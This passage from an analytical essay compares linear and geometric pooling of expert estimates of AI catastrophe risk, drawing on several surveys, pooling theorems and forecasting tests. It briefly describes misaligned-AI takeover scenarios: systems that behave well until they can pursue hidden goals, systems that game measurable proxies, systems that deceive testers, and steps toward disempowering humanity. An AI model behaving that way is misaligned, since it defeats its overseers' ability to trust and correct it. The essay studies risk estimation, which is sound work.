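The severity scale may also favour misuse. In pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks were already costing more than $10 billion a year. They cite an estimate of damage from cybercrime, so cyberattacks already cause large losses of the kind the scale counts. For harm to democracy, an authoritarian takeover is only "severe", and a catastrophe requires global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. A very expensive computer virus might therefore count as a catastrophe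 when a coup in one country would not.

### A separate panel for each risk

The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, except when naming their top concerns. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralization and 125 in misalignment. These numbers add up to more than 272, so some experts claimed more than one area, but the mean for each risk still comes from a different group.

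Using separate panels for different risks weakens the comparison. When the same people rate every risk, a risk that all of them consider more likely ranks first under every pooling rule. With separate panels, it can rank lower. Suppose two experts each put weapons at 10% and misalignment at 15%, and a third rates only weapons, at 40%. The mean is then 20% for weapons and 15% for misalignment, although both experts who rated the two risks thought misalignment more likely.

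The question about top concerns avoids this problem, because every expert saw all 24 risks and could choose three. It gives the same order, which is somewhat reassuring. But weapons and cyberattacks lead power centralization by fewer than ten people, and concern mixes likelihood with severity. The list may also have split votes among several narrow options that one broad option would have collected. An expert who fears an AI takeover could choose misalignment, dangerous capabilities or loss of human agency, and might have used the other two choices on something else.

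### Where dangerous capabilities belong

"Dangerous capabilities" had the highest mean chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%. This risk covers AI systems that acquire abilities such as deception, weapons design, hacking or spreading copies of themselves. Under the definition, these abilities could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or a simple failure. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calls this a broader category than weapons and cyberattacks.

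Which risk ranks first in the published order depends partly on whether this category counts as misuse or misalignment. If it counts as misuse, misuse stays first. If it counts as misalignment, the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is at least 21.5%, since a combined category can't be less likely than one of its parts. That is half a percentage point above the figure for weapons and cyberattacks, so misalignment ranks first, although a difference that small means little with intervals this wide.

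Splitting the 21.5% between the two would require knowing how much of it each expert attributed to people and how much to AI systems. Adding whole categories would count some catastrophes twice. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the separate probabilities into an overall figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

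The experts did not always keep the categories separate. Saeri and colleagues classify harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks. But one expert justified a rating for dangerous capabilities by citing casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. That rating therefore included some of the danger the expert saw in deliberate use.

### Disagreement about the worst outcomes

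Saeri and colleagues found that experts' scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", the middle level of the scale, but that the experts disagreed most sharply about how many points to give to catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical rates, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

The bootstrap intervals roughly show how far apart the answers were. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks is 12.4 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The panel had 84 experts, so multiplying by the square root of 84 gives a standard deviation of about 29 points. Answers can't be below zero, so if they were spread symmetrically around their mean of 21%, the standard deviation could be at most 21 points. Some experts must therefore have given figures far above the mean,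 and the typical answer was probably well below it. The same calculation for power centralization also gives a standard deviation of about 29 points, around a mean of only 18%.

In their anonymous comments on misalignment, the experts seem to be imagining different technologies. One expected that by 2030 AI models would complete tasks that would take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. That expert thought this would be enough for a sustained attack on critical infrastructure, and considered a catastrophe quite likely without safeguards. Another expected many narrow systems that would cause frequent smaller failures, and so put less weight on extreme outcomes. Others doubted that AI systems have goals of their own.

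With answers this skewed, another pooling rule could easily produce a different order. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric pool of the points each expert gave to catastrophe. Ideally, they would repeat the calculation with only the experts who rated all three risks, to remove the problem of separate panels. If the misalignment panel contains more very low answers than the weapons panel, as the comments suggest it might, the geometric pool would probably increase misuse's lead over misalignment. The effect on the median is harder to guess.

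Zeros would be an obstacle to calculating the geometric pool. An expert who divides 100 points among five levels of harm can easily give none to the last level, catastrophe. At least one expert did so for discrimination by AI systems, giving 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm. People who find misalignment implausible may well have given catastrophe no points for that risk, so an analyst would have to replace the zeros before pooling.

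If a quarter of the misalignment panel wrote zero, replacing the zeros with 0.1% instead of 1% would divide the pooled odds by about 1.8. That is larger than the gap in the published means, where the odds for weapons and cyberattacks are about 1.3 times those for misalignment. Anyone who reanalyses the data should therefore report results for several replacement values.

### Where AI safety leaders would move effort

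The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for leaders working on risks to humanity's survival. In February 2026 its organisers surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, they gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is higher than the median.

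This question does not divide the risk into types, so the answers can't be used to rank them. Some respondents also interpreted it differently. One did not count a future without today's humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was considerably more likely, but said disempowerment might not be bad.

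The organisers did ask whether the community should put more or less effort into each type of risk on the current margin, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, for instance through a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

These leaders do not necessarily consider a human takeover more likely than a misaligned one. Someone might put misaligned takeover at 30% and human takeover at 10% and still want to move staff to human takeover because few people work on it. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected how neglected each risk was. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they expected national security agencies to deal with it, and more on authoritarian states because they saw those agencies as a likely source of the danger.

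The −0.14 also combines two groups with opposite views, divided by when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Respondents who gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The score could have been positive if more people from the first group had attended the summit.

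One critic objected that the organisers had partly selected people who shared a set of views, given them memos by prominent figures arguing for more work on human takeover, polled them, and then presented the result as agreement among leaders. The critic guessed that the invited cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also thought respondents had interpreted the resources question differently, with some assuming a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another, and others assuming new money, which would let them vote for more of everything.

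An organiser agreed that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, and that its agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised human takeover. But the memos were soon sorted by attendees' votes, and attendees heavily upvoted those about the dangers of aligned AI. The organiser didn't have full data, but thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

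This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the memos influenced the result, but a weaker one to the charge of selection, because votes from the same invited group can't show what people outside it believe. Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the cluster that the critic described, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The invitations concerned this commenter less than the averaging of a few leading thinkers' answers with those of many less influential attendees. An attendee thought about half of the five schools were decently represented. A different pooling rule would not make up for missing views, because any rule can only combine the answers of the people who were asked.

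### An older survey with no clear winner

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published an earlier survey of AI safety and governance researchers. They contacted 135 people and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the five scenarios, three of which involve misaligned AI. In one, a system rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people and pursues goals nobody has tested. In another, many AI systems behave well until a disruption lets them pursue their real goals. In the third, AI systems improve measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as the number of reported crimes, while the real aims suffer. The other two scenarios are a war between countries caused by AI and deliberate misuse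 of AI.

The five scenarios received similar estimates, with medians between 10% and 12.5% and means between 15% and 18%. The estimates for "other" were higher, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Among the misaligned scenarios, the mean was 18% for the one about measurable stand-ins and 16% for each of the other two.

Grouping the scenarios by type changes the result. The median respondent gave the three misaligned scenarios a total of 50%, far more than misuse received. Their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%, which is possible because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians. Concentration of power had no scenario of its own. Astral Codex Ten includes permanent dictatorships and a ruling class of billionaires under misuse, alongside terrorists with new weapons, so we cannot use the survey to rank concentration of power against misuse.

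Although the averages were similar, many individual respondents held strong opinions. About three quarters gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were not confident in their answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Each respondent's division of the probability among the scenarios also counted equally, regardless of how likely they thought a catastrophe was. According to Astral Codex Ten, their estimates of that overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

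Respondents tended to worry more about scenarios close to their own work, which is relevant to the Delphi ranking. People in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to the difficulty of making AI do what we want. Astral Codex Ten estimates the difference from the graphs as roughly 10% versus 15%.

If specialists generally overestimate the risk they study, each Delphi panel probably inflated its figure. The order would stay the same if they all did so to the same degree. But if only the weapons panel inflated its figure by this much, its 21% should have been about 14%, which would put misuse last. Neither survey can show whether the effect was equal across the panels. Comparing the ratings of Delphi participants who belonged to several panels with those of participants who belonged to only one would provide a partial check.

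### One panel with three thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. In Wave 9 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked about several AI-related dangers. The table gives three of the results.

| Event | Deadline | Assumption about AI progress | Median expert |
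|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| At least two more of the ten largest economies become authoritarian | 2040 | Rapid | About 25% |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | Rapid | 5% |

These figures are not comparable estimates of misuse, concentration and misalignment, so they don't support ranking the risks in that order. The 62% is high mainly because it refers to a much smaller event. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times as many as 50. The deadlines and assumptions also differ. Even with the same assumption of rapid progress, the experts' median for the deadliest event was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

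The events do not match the three risks either. Forecasters most often expected the 50-death event to come from cyberattacks or errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. The 50-death question therefore mixes misuse with accidents, and the catastrophe question does not separate misuse from misalignment.

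The question about authoritarianism counts authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies, whether or not AI is the cause. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes only two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected the count to stay at about two when the question assumed nothing about AI progress. Some democracies might fail even if AI made no further progress. To estimate concentration risk, we would need to know how much AI adds to the chance of such failures, and how many of them would put extreme power in a few hands.

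Which forecasters give higher probabilities can also depend on the threshold. Superforecasters put the chance of the 50-death event at 70%, experts at 62%, and the general public at 35%. For extreme outcomes, research that Saeri and colleagues cite has often found that experts give much higher probabilities than superforecasters. A ranking that used superforecasters' figures for a small event and experts' figures for an extreme one would exaggerate both.

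### No comparison of rules on the same estimates

No published study appears to have applied several pooling rules to one panel's estimates of all three risks. The closest is *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed machine learning researchers about when AI will reach certain milestones and compared two ways of pooling their forecasts. It covers dates rather than catastrophes, but it shows that the choice of pooling rule can change one part of a forecast and leave another almost unchanged.

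The researchers turned each person's answers into a curve showing the probability that a milestone would arrive by any given year. One method of combining the curves, a linear pool, averages their heights at each year. The other describes each curve by two numbers, its shape and its scale, and draws a single curve from the median of each. The researchers had planned to use the average but switched to the medians and kept the average as a check. The year by which the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving was very close under both methods, but the curve from the medians was steeper.

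Suppose one person is almost sure that a milestone will arrive in 2035 and another is almost sure of 2055. The average of their probability curves jumps to 50% in 2035 and stays there until 2055. A curve with settings midway between theirs instead rises steeply around 2045, a date neither of them considers likely. Both methods put the middle of the forecast between the two people's dates, but the average gives a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by 2040, while the other method gives almost no chance. Estimates of AI catastrophe are more like the forecast for 2040, because some experts put the chance near zero and others put it very high.

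## Arithmetic mean or geometric mean of odds: the arguments and the evidence

In the five-forecaster example, the linear pool ranks misalignment first and the geometric pool ranks misuse first. Nobody has been able to check which rule is more accurate for AI catastrophes, so the arguments for each rely on general principles about how a pooled probability should behave and on tests with forecasts of more ordinary events.

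### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 50% and another at 2%. Both then learn something they consider three times as likely if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' theorem, each forecaster's odds triple. The first goes from odds of 1 to 3, or 75%, and the second from 1/49 to 3/49, or 5.8%.

An analyst could pool the original estimates and update the result, or let both forecasters update and then pool. With the geometric pool, the order makes no difference. The original estimates pool to odds of 1/7, or 12.5%, and the update triples those odds to 3/7, or 30%. The updated estimates pool to the square root of 3 × 3/49, which is also 3/7. With the linear pool, the original estimates average 26%, which updates to 51.3%, but the updated estimates average 40.4%.

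The geometric pool gives the same result whether you pool the estimates before or after updating on shared evidence, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, consider it very compelling. Without it, two agencies could survey the same experts, learn the same facts and publish different figures, only because one ran its survey before the news and the other after.

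The property holds only for evidence whose strength the forecasters agree on. If an AI system deceives its testers, one forecaster may think this triples the odds of catastrophe while another thinks it leaves them unchanged. An analyst then has no shared update to apply to the pooled figure.

Defenders of the linear pool reply that the evidence should also change how much weight each forecaster gets. Suppose the evidence had a 60% chance of turning up if the risk is real and a 20% chance if not. The first forecaster should have given it a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the second 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.208. The first forecaster predicted it better and so deserves more weight. If the weights start equal and change in proportion to these two probabilities, they become 0.658 and 0.342. The weighted average of the updated forecasts, 75% and 5.8%, is then 51.3%, the same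 as if the forecasts had been pooled before updating on the evidence.

So the linear pool can also give the same answer in either order, as long as the analyst knows how likely each forecaster thought the evidence was. An analyst who sees only the updated estimates can't adjust the weights and will get 40.4%. The geometric pool gives the same answer in either order only if the weights stay fixed. Applying the new weights to the updated log odds would give 44% instead of 30%. Anyone who uses the geometric pool because of external Bayesianity must therefore assume that the evidence has no bearing on which forecaster to trust.

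### Recovering what the forecasters know

Another argument for the geometric pool is that it can reconstruct the forecasters' combined evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, examine this argument with an example in which someone tosses a coin twice. Two people both start with a probability of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed order. One then sees only that the first toss lands heads, and the other sees only that the second lands tails. Their combined evidence is enough to be certain that the coin landed heads, then tails.

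When applied to the four possible sequences, the geometric pool gives that sequence a probability of 100%. The arithmetic mean gives it 1/3, and also gives 1/3 each to two heads and two tails, although one person has ruled out two heads and the other has ruled out two tails.

Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that this does much to recommend the geometric pool. Other rules pass the same test, including one that uses the harmonic mean. If the two people start with different beliefs, the geometric pool mixes those beliefs as well as the evidence, which doesn't suit someone who trusts their own starting point and needs only the other person's data. And a person who reports a probability for every possible sequence has already revealed what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them.

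Forecasters of AI catastrophe usually report one number per risk. When people report only one number, the arithmetic mean can do better than the geometric mean of odds. Suppose two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. One sees 20 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees no heads in a different 100. They should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 20.6% and 1.0%, respectively. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would say 10.4%. The arithmetic mean of the two reports is 10.8%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 4.8%.

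Pettigrew and Weisberg show more generally that when the samples are large and equal in size, the arithmetic mean of the two predictions closely matches the prediction from all the data. The better rule depends on the kind of evidence behind the estimates. If each forecaster has ruled out different possibilities, the arithmetic mean wastes information. If each has seen a separate sample of similar cases, the geometric mean gives too much influence to the forecaster whose sample happened to include no instance of the event. Neither description fits AI catastrophe well, since nobody has a sample of catastrophes and few people can rule anything out.

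### Adding up the parts

The linear pool's main theoretical advantage is marginalisation, which means that the pooled probability of a merged category equals the sum of the pooled probabilities of its parts. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the arithmetic mean, gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen.

| Expert | A | B | C |
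|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric pool | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The geometric pools add up to 97.4%, although one of the three outcomes must occur. C gets 32.5%, so the category "A or B" gets 67.5%, but A and B pooled separately add up to only 65%. With linear pooling, the averages add up correctly as long as each expert's numbers do.

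One reader of the essay proposed fixing this by rescaling the geometric pools to add up to 100%, which gives each outcome a third. The reader argued that the need to add up to 100% is background information like any other. The author replied that A's probability would then depend on which other questions the experts had to answer. An analyst who asks only about A gets 32.5%, and one who also asks about B and C gets 33.3%. In this example the extra questions can only raise A's figure, whatever the experts believe about B and C, so an analyst who knows this in advance should raise the estimate before asking them.

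The inconsistency is under one percentage point here, but it grows as experts disagree more. It also affects how merging or splitting risk categories changes a ranking.

### What no fixed formula can do

Genest proved in 1984 that the only pooling rules with both properties are dictatorial, which means they always return the same forecaster's estimate.

The result follows because, when a question has at least three possible outcomes, a rule that satisfies marginalisation must be a weighted average of probabilities. Allard and colleagues note that the average may also include a fixed prior, and that some weights may be negative. But a weighted average is not externally Bayesian. In the example with 50% and 2%, evidence for the risk raises the low estimate by a larger factor than the high one, so averaging the updated estimates gives less than updating the average, whatever the weights, unless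 one forecaster has all the weight.

Allard and colleagues credit a companion result about the geometric pool to Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). It covers yes-or-no questions and assumes that the pooling rule orders sets of estimates consistently, that each source contributes independently of the others, and that small changes in the estimates don't make the result jump. Under those assumptions, the only externally Bayesian rules are geometric pools, possibly with unequal weights.

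Dietrich and List derive the linear pool from different conditions. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the probabilities people give that event, and the rule must preserve certain unanimous judgements. If there are at least three possible outcomes and every set of outcomes counts as an event, only weighted averages of people's probabilities satisfy both conditions. If people submit yes-or-no judgements instead, similar conditions lead to dictatorship, meaning that the group always adopts one person's judgements.

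These theorems limit what a fixed formula can do when it uses only the current estimates. They do not apply to the linear pool with changing weights, which also uses the forecasters' earlier predictions. Marginalisation matters little while misalignment, misuse and concentration remain separate yes-or-no questions that nobody tries to combine. An analyst can accept the theorems and still choose either rule, depending on which inconsistency would do more damage.

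In their review of pooling rules, Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool may be justifiable on procedural grounds, as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not on epistemic grounds, as the way a rational person would learn from the group. They allow that the geometric pool may have an epistemic justification, depending on what information the forecasters have. Their judgment of the linear pool seems too harsh, because there is at least one situation in which a rational person should average the probabilities. It is easiest to see in a bet.

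### Fair bets

Suppose a fair coin flip decides which of two biased coins someone will toss. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Before the flip, the probability that the chosen coin will land heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%, which would be a terrible price for a bet on heads.

Estimates of 99% and 1% are an argument against taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, but people sometimes use them against the geometric mean of the odds too. The odds are 99 and 1/99, so their geometric mean is 1, which gives a pooled probability of 50%.

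The two rules do give different answers in an uneven example. Suppose the fair coin decides whether someone plays a game with a 1% chance of winning or one with a 49% chance. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric pool is 9.0%. A bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. Someone who relied on the geometric pool would expect to lose about $11 per bet and would refuse. But over 100 bets a player should expect to win about 25 times, gaining $2,000, and lose about 75 times, losing $1,500, for a profit of $500.

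The arithmetic mean is right here because exactly one of the two probabilities applies, and each is equally likely to be the correct one. Allard and colleagues likewise describe the linear pool as an experiment that first selects a population at random and then draws an event from it. They think this poorly describes their own field, where several instruments give partial information about the same piece of ground.

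Even when exactly one expert is right, averaging the probabilities gives the wrong answer for some quantities. In one critic's example, two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is 505 years. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities implies only about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 96. The safest procedure is to calculate the quantity that matters under each expert's view and average the results. Expected deaths from a catastrophe of known size are proportional to its probability, so for that quantity the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives the right answer.

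### Sevilla's case and the replies to it

Jaime Sevilla, the best-known advocate of the geometric mean of odds in discussions of AI risk, recommends it as the default for combining forecasts. Sevilla relies mainly on its record in forecasting tests, treats external Bayesianity as a weaker supporting argument, and adds that the arithmetic mean throws away information from extreme forecasts.

Sevilla illustrates the last point with an outsider who gives an event a 10% probability and an insider with privileged information. The arithmetic mean is about 5% whether the insider's estimate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second, so it reflects what the insider knows.

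*Average probabilities, not log odds* disputes the assumption that the more extreme number comes from the better-informed person. Suppose two experts predict the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin, while the first expert's tiny probability reflects only ignorance.

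Readers of the essay offered two cases with identical estimates. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a very good buy, but the tenth person is obviously wrong. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and answer 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers 1 in 10. A formula that uses only the estimates gives the same result in both cases, so it can't get both right.

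The dispute about AI resembles both cases. Someone who puts the risk from misalignment at 0.1% may have seen many confident predictions of disaster fail, and someone who puts it at 60% may have a specific argument about how AI training goes wrong, so each can regard the other as less informed.

The essay also objects that one unreliable source with an extreme answer can strongly influence the geometric mean. Sevilla partly accepts this, and recommends removing badly calibrated outliers where possible and otherwise using a rule that resists them, such as the median. But judging that a forecaster of AI catastrophe is badly calibrated requires a view about how likely catastrophe is.

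Sevilla's most important concession is an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, an analyst might estimate when advanced AI will arrive, first assuming that it will come from today's kind of neural network and then that it will come from simulated human brains. Only one assumption can hold, so Sevilla would average the probabilities. The geometric pool is for estimates from people who have already weighed all the considerations, including one another's arguments.

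Sevilla and the essay agree that the arithmetic mean is right when one model is correct and nobody knows which, but they differ about whether experts' estimates are usually like that. A forecaster who reaches 60% by taking one theory of AI for granted is closer to that case, which Sevilla treats as an exception. One who reaches 60% after giving several theories some weight is closer to Sevilla's default case, where the geometric mean of odds applies. Surveys of AI risk rarely ask respondents which they did. Whether to treat whole worldviews as rival hypotheses is a further question.

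The essay concedes that the arithmetic mean can be wrong when experts have independent evidence. Two reports of 25% should combine to 10% if both experts started from 50%, but to 50% if they started from 10%. A reader also described a simulation in which the geometric mean of odds outperforms the arithmetic mean. The forecasters watch the same developing situation but stop at different times, and nobody knows who watched longest. Those who watched longer tend to give more extreme forecasts, so giving extreme forecasts more influence improves the pooled estimate.

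### Tests on resolved questions

Since the arguments depend on what forecasters know and how they reason, both sides accept that results matter. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both measures, but the log score's penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

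In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their own rule, which averages the log odds and then extremizes the result, beat several widely used alternatives. According to Sevilla's summary, the geometric mean of odds without extremizing also beat the arithmetic mean and the median, though some more complicated rules did better.

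The extremized version won the test, but the theorem does not support it, because extremizing destroys external Bayesianity. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) multiplies the average log odds by two, as Satopää and colleagues recommend. With this factor, the forecasters at 50% and 2% pool to 2%, which updates to 5.8%. If they update before pooling, the result is 15.5%.

One of Sevilla's readers made a larger comparison, using 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The reader pooled the forecasts in several ways, both with equal weights and with more weight on recent forecasts.

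| Rule | Brier, recent forecasts weighted | Log, recent forecasts weighted | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric pool, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric pool beats the arithmetic mean in every column. But when recent forecasts are weighted more heavily, its Brier score is only 0.006 better than the arithmetic mean's, while the weighting itself improves the geometric pool's score by 0.014. Extremizing barely changes the Brier score and makes the log score worse. In a later comparison limited to 330 more recent questions, the geometric pool scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the arithmetic mean 0.094, so the geometric pool's lead over the arithmetic mean had shrunk to 0.004.

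Only some tests favour the geometric pool. Allard and colleagues found that it predicted best and the linear pool worst in simulations of geological data. But the two rules performed about equally well in a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered general-knowledge questions. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules seldom differ much. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) pools repeated forecasts by an AI system and finds that averaging log odds does not consistently beat averaging probabilities. The researchers prefer log odds on one set of questions, but they describe that preference as empirical, not formal. Part of the benefit there is specific to software, because the system enters 50% when a run fails, and 50% has log odds of zero, so it does relatively little harm to the average.

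The same paper proves that the arithmetic mean's Brier score is never worse than the forecasters' average score, but the geometric pool has no such guarantee. For the earlier forecasts of 50% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric pool is 3.1%.

| Brier score | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two forecasters | 0.624 | 0.125 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.562 | 0.063 |
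| Geometric pool | 0.940 | 0.001 |

The geometric pool scores much worse than the forecasters do on average if the event happens, and almost perfectly if it doesn't. Over many such questions, it scores better than the arithmetic mean if the events happen less than about 14% of the time, and worse if they happen more often. The result of a test between the rules therefore depends largely on how often events happen when forecasters disagree like this. Under the log score, neither rule can do worse than the forecasters do on average.

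### Why the results may not carry over to catastrophes

Nobody knows that frequency for AI catastrophes. In the five-forecaster example, the two rules put misalignment at 16.5% and 3.2%. Over 20 comparable disputes, the higher figure would imply about three catastrophes and the lower one fewer than one, but nobody has that many disputes to count.

The tests also contain few of the very low estimates on which the two rules differ most. The Metaculus comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* used superforecaster data on 123 events, but these were not rare events, since 23 of them happened, and the analysis replaced every forecast of 0% with 0.1%. In Sevilla's simulations, the two rules typically differed by no more than three percentage points when ten forecasts were mostly between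 10% and 90%, but they differed by up to 18 points when the forecasts were mostly between 0.7% and 99.2%.

A good Brier score also wouldn't show that a rule handles small probabilities well. If an event happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds only 0.00008 to the expected score, about a seventieth of the gap between the two rules on Metaculus. A pooling rule could be badly wrong about every risk below 1% and still win a tournament because of its other forecasts.

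A rule can also score well because it offsets a bias in the crowd's forecasts. Metaculus users used to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve yes. The geometric mean of the raw probabilities, which is incoherent, did slightly better than the geometric pool in the first Metaculus comparison, with a Brier score of 0.114, because it pushes every figure down. When Sevilla reversed the questions so that yes became no, this rule scored significantly worse, and in a later test it no longer beat the geometric pool. The geometric pool tends to give lower figures than the arithmetic mean, which helps if forecasters exaggerate unlikely events and hurts if they underestimate them. Nobody knows whether forecasters exaggerate or underestimate the chance of AI catastrophe.

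The tests are a reason to prefer the geometric pool for ordinary questions where many people with overlapping information give moderate forecasts, but they are weak evidence about estimates that range from 0.1% to 60%.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a headline estimate of 1.6% for misalignment risk, using the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean of the same simulated results is 9.7%. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at about 15% and said a figure below 3% would greatly change its plans. Only the geometric mean falls below that threshold. If everyone agreed that misuse stood at 5%, misalignment would rank below misuse with the geometric mean and above it with the arithmetic mean.

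Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six steps. Assuming someone invents artificial general intelligence, there must be strong incentives to build and use it, and safe systems must be harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones. No one can have deliberately ordered the catastrophe, which excludes misuse. The AI must then get the opportunity to do great damage, go on to disempower humanity, and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. Respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming the previous ones had happened.

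The geometric pools of the answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%. Multiplying them gives 18.7%. When Bates asked the same people directly for the probability of catastrophe, the geometric pool of their answers was 23.2%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the six together. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Many were low because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a low answer at another. If four answers are 60% and one is 10%, the product is only 1.3% even when the sixth is 100%. The 1.6% figure is the geometric pool of all the simulated products.

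The most direct objection is that the geometric mean is the wrong average for what Bates says the simulations represent. Bates describes them as possible worlds, each with its own level of risk, and says we probably live in one of the safer ones. If so, this is like the game with a 1% or 49% chance of winning, and the overall probability is the arithmetic mean. One reader pointed out that Bates gives a 7.6% chance to worlds where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is already more than the geometric pool's 1.6%. Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric pool and replied that any single number is misleading. That is a fair point about planning, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability.

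Another problem is that the simulations mix answers from different people, which assumes that someone who is optimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be optimistic about the next. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers at random, the arithmetic mean of the products is only 2.6%, because almost every product combines some of the pessimist's high numbers with some of the optimist's low ones, a set of answers that neither forecaster gave.

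Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead.

| Calculation | Geometric pool | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |

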